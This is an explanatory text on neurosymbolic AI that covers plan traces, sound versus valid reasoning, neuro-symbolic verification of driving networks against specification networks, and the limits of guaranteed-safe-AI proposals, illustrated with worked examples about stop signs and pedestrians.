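A useful trace of a plan shows which earlier step made each precondition true. For example, a robot might pick up an eraser, wipe the table and put the eraser in a bin. The first step makes Holding(eraser) true, and the other two require it. Deleting this effect from the first step makes the rest of the plan fail, which confirms the predicate's role.

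Long plans have too many of these links to read at once, so it is easier to follow one predicate at a time. A plan with 31 steps and four preconditions per step, for example, has 124 links. The links also show only why each step is possible, not why the planner chose this plan over another. To learn that, one can make the planner start with the alternative and see where it gets stuck. In the table-setting problem where the shortest recorded route took 20 actions instead of four, this test would have revealed the gap in the training data.

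### Valid reasoning from a false premise

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A trace can establish only validity. When the faulty extractor makes the car stop for a pedestrian, the argument in the trace is valid and its conclusion is correct, but the premise "there is a red light" is false.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations in general. An explicit reasoner's explanations are faithful to its own computation, but they do not show how the network produced the symbols.

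Additional rules can sometimes catch a false premise. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) describes rules that infer a red light from the behaviour of other vehicles. If the network misses the light but nearby cars stop at the junction, the program can detect the inconsistency. This helps only if the two sources of evidence are not wrong at the same time. If the network wrongly reports a red light while the cars ahead are stopping for a pedestrian, a rule like this might confirm the mistake.

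### What a proof about a learned concept establishes

A trace explains one decision, whereas verification tries to prove something about every input in some range. For properties that involve things like stop signs, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network, the *specification network*, in place of a definition. If f is the driving network and g detects stop signs, the property is:

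for every picture x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Their program translates every neuron of both networks into an arithmetic constraint. It then uses a solver to search for a picture where g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If no such picture exists, the property holds. Otherwise the solver returns one as a counterexample.

Xie and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits and traffic signs. One property required the main network to recognise a certain class whenever the specification network did. For digits, every check that finished produced a counterexample. For traffic signs, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, the property held for all the networks, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution. This is surprising because the networks were trained separately and the property covers every possible image, including random noise. The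 property would also hold if the specification network never output "yes", because there would be no cases to check.

What such a proof establishes is a relation between two networks. It becomes a claim about real stop signs only together with the detector's error rate. Let m be the share of stop signs that g misses. If f brakes whenever g detects a sign, f can fail only at signs that g misses:

P(f does not brake | stop sign) ≤ m

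The proof does not provide m, so someone has to measure it on labelled pictures. If g detects all of 400 stop signs, m is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but only for pictures like the ones in the test.

The result also depends on which network supplies the concept. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians, and uses the "pedestrian" output of the ambulance's own faulty extractor. That output never turns on, so the property is trivially true. With a separate, accurate pedestrian detector, the check fails and returns a picture of a pedestrian for whom the ambulance would not stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably giving it a different design. Even then, two networks that learn only from "stop" and "go" under the same rule may acquire the same shortcut.

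There is a practical obstacle too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the standard file formats can refer to only one network. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, avoid this by joining two networks and a rule into a single computation. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to accelerate or brake. The rule requires braking if either object is present. The probability that the outputs satisfy it is:

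brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

With brake at 0.7, accelerate at 0.3, red light at 0.6 and car in front at 0.8, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The program tries to prove that the probability stays above 0.5 for every small change to the picture.

The program uses interval arithmetic, which is fast but can underestimate the minimum. Finding the exact minimum might require trying all 2ⁿ combinations of the upper and lower bounds of n outputs. Suppose that brake lies between 0.6 and 0.9, accelerate lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the product of the last two factors is at least 0.48. Because brake and accelerate add up to 1, the true minimum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.792. Interval arithmetic combines the two lower bounds, which cannot occur together, and gets 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.648. A proof found this way is correct, but if the program finds none, the property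 may still hold.

Manginas and colleagues applied the method to real dashcam pictures, which took about 0.09 seconds each. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.00001, the program proved the property for 96.8% of the test pictures. At 0.0001 the figure was 82.6%, and at 0.001 it was zero. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, as is common, even 0.001 is only about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the guarantee covers only changes too small for anyone to see.

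The formula can also give a high value when the detector makes a serious mistake. Suppose the detector misses a red light and outputs 0.05 for both objects, while the other network gives accelerate a probability of 0.9. The result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.91, so the system satisfies its rule even though the car drives through the red light. The risk was limited in this experiment because the researchers had trained the detector on labels and it was 97.2% accurate on test pictures. There is no such reason to trust an extractor trained only on actions.

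### Safety guarantees and their critics

Some researchers want to give much more powerful AI systems guarantees of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components. A *world model* predicts the consequences of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which consequences are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification or limits the probability of a violation. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so people have to be able to trust that model and should ideally understand it. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. It places trained simulators that nobody can inspect near the bottom and causal models that human experts have fully audited higher up.

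Learned concepts can enter such a system in two places. A specification such as "no human comes to harm" needs a symbol for humans, and the world model needs a description of the current situation, which comes from sensors. If a neural network supplies either of these, the proof depends on the network's concepts being correctly grounded.

One way to reduce this dependence is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example, in which a program extracted Python code for addition from a trained network and another tool proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. But a concept such as "pedestrian" lacks the exact definition that addition has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among several research directions and illustrates its limit with a physicist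 who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that some proposals would require knowledge of biology far beyond current science. The speaker welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. These objections are convincing against proofs about everything an AI system might do to the world, but less so against a narrow claim, such as that a car brakes whenever a certain detector recognises a stop sign. Existing tools can check such a claim for small networks.

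Engineers can strengthen a narrow claim by using several detectors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the failure rates of two components multiply if their failures are independent. For example, if a camera system and a laser system each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, only 0.01% are missed by both. But if both systems have learned the same shortcut, they fail on the same scenes, and the combined rate stays at 1%.

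Another safeguard is a *shield*, a program that checks each action while the system runs and blocks those that violate a specification. Marra and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. A shield that blocks "go" whenever "pedestrian" is on would not stop the ambulance with the faulty extractor, because that symbol never turns on. Where full certification is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest probability bounds, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. It is still an open question when guarantees for the components extend to the whole system.
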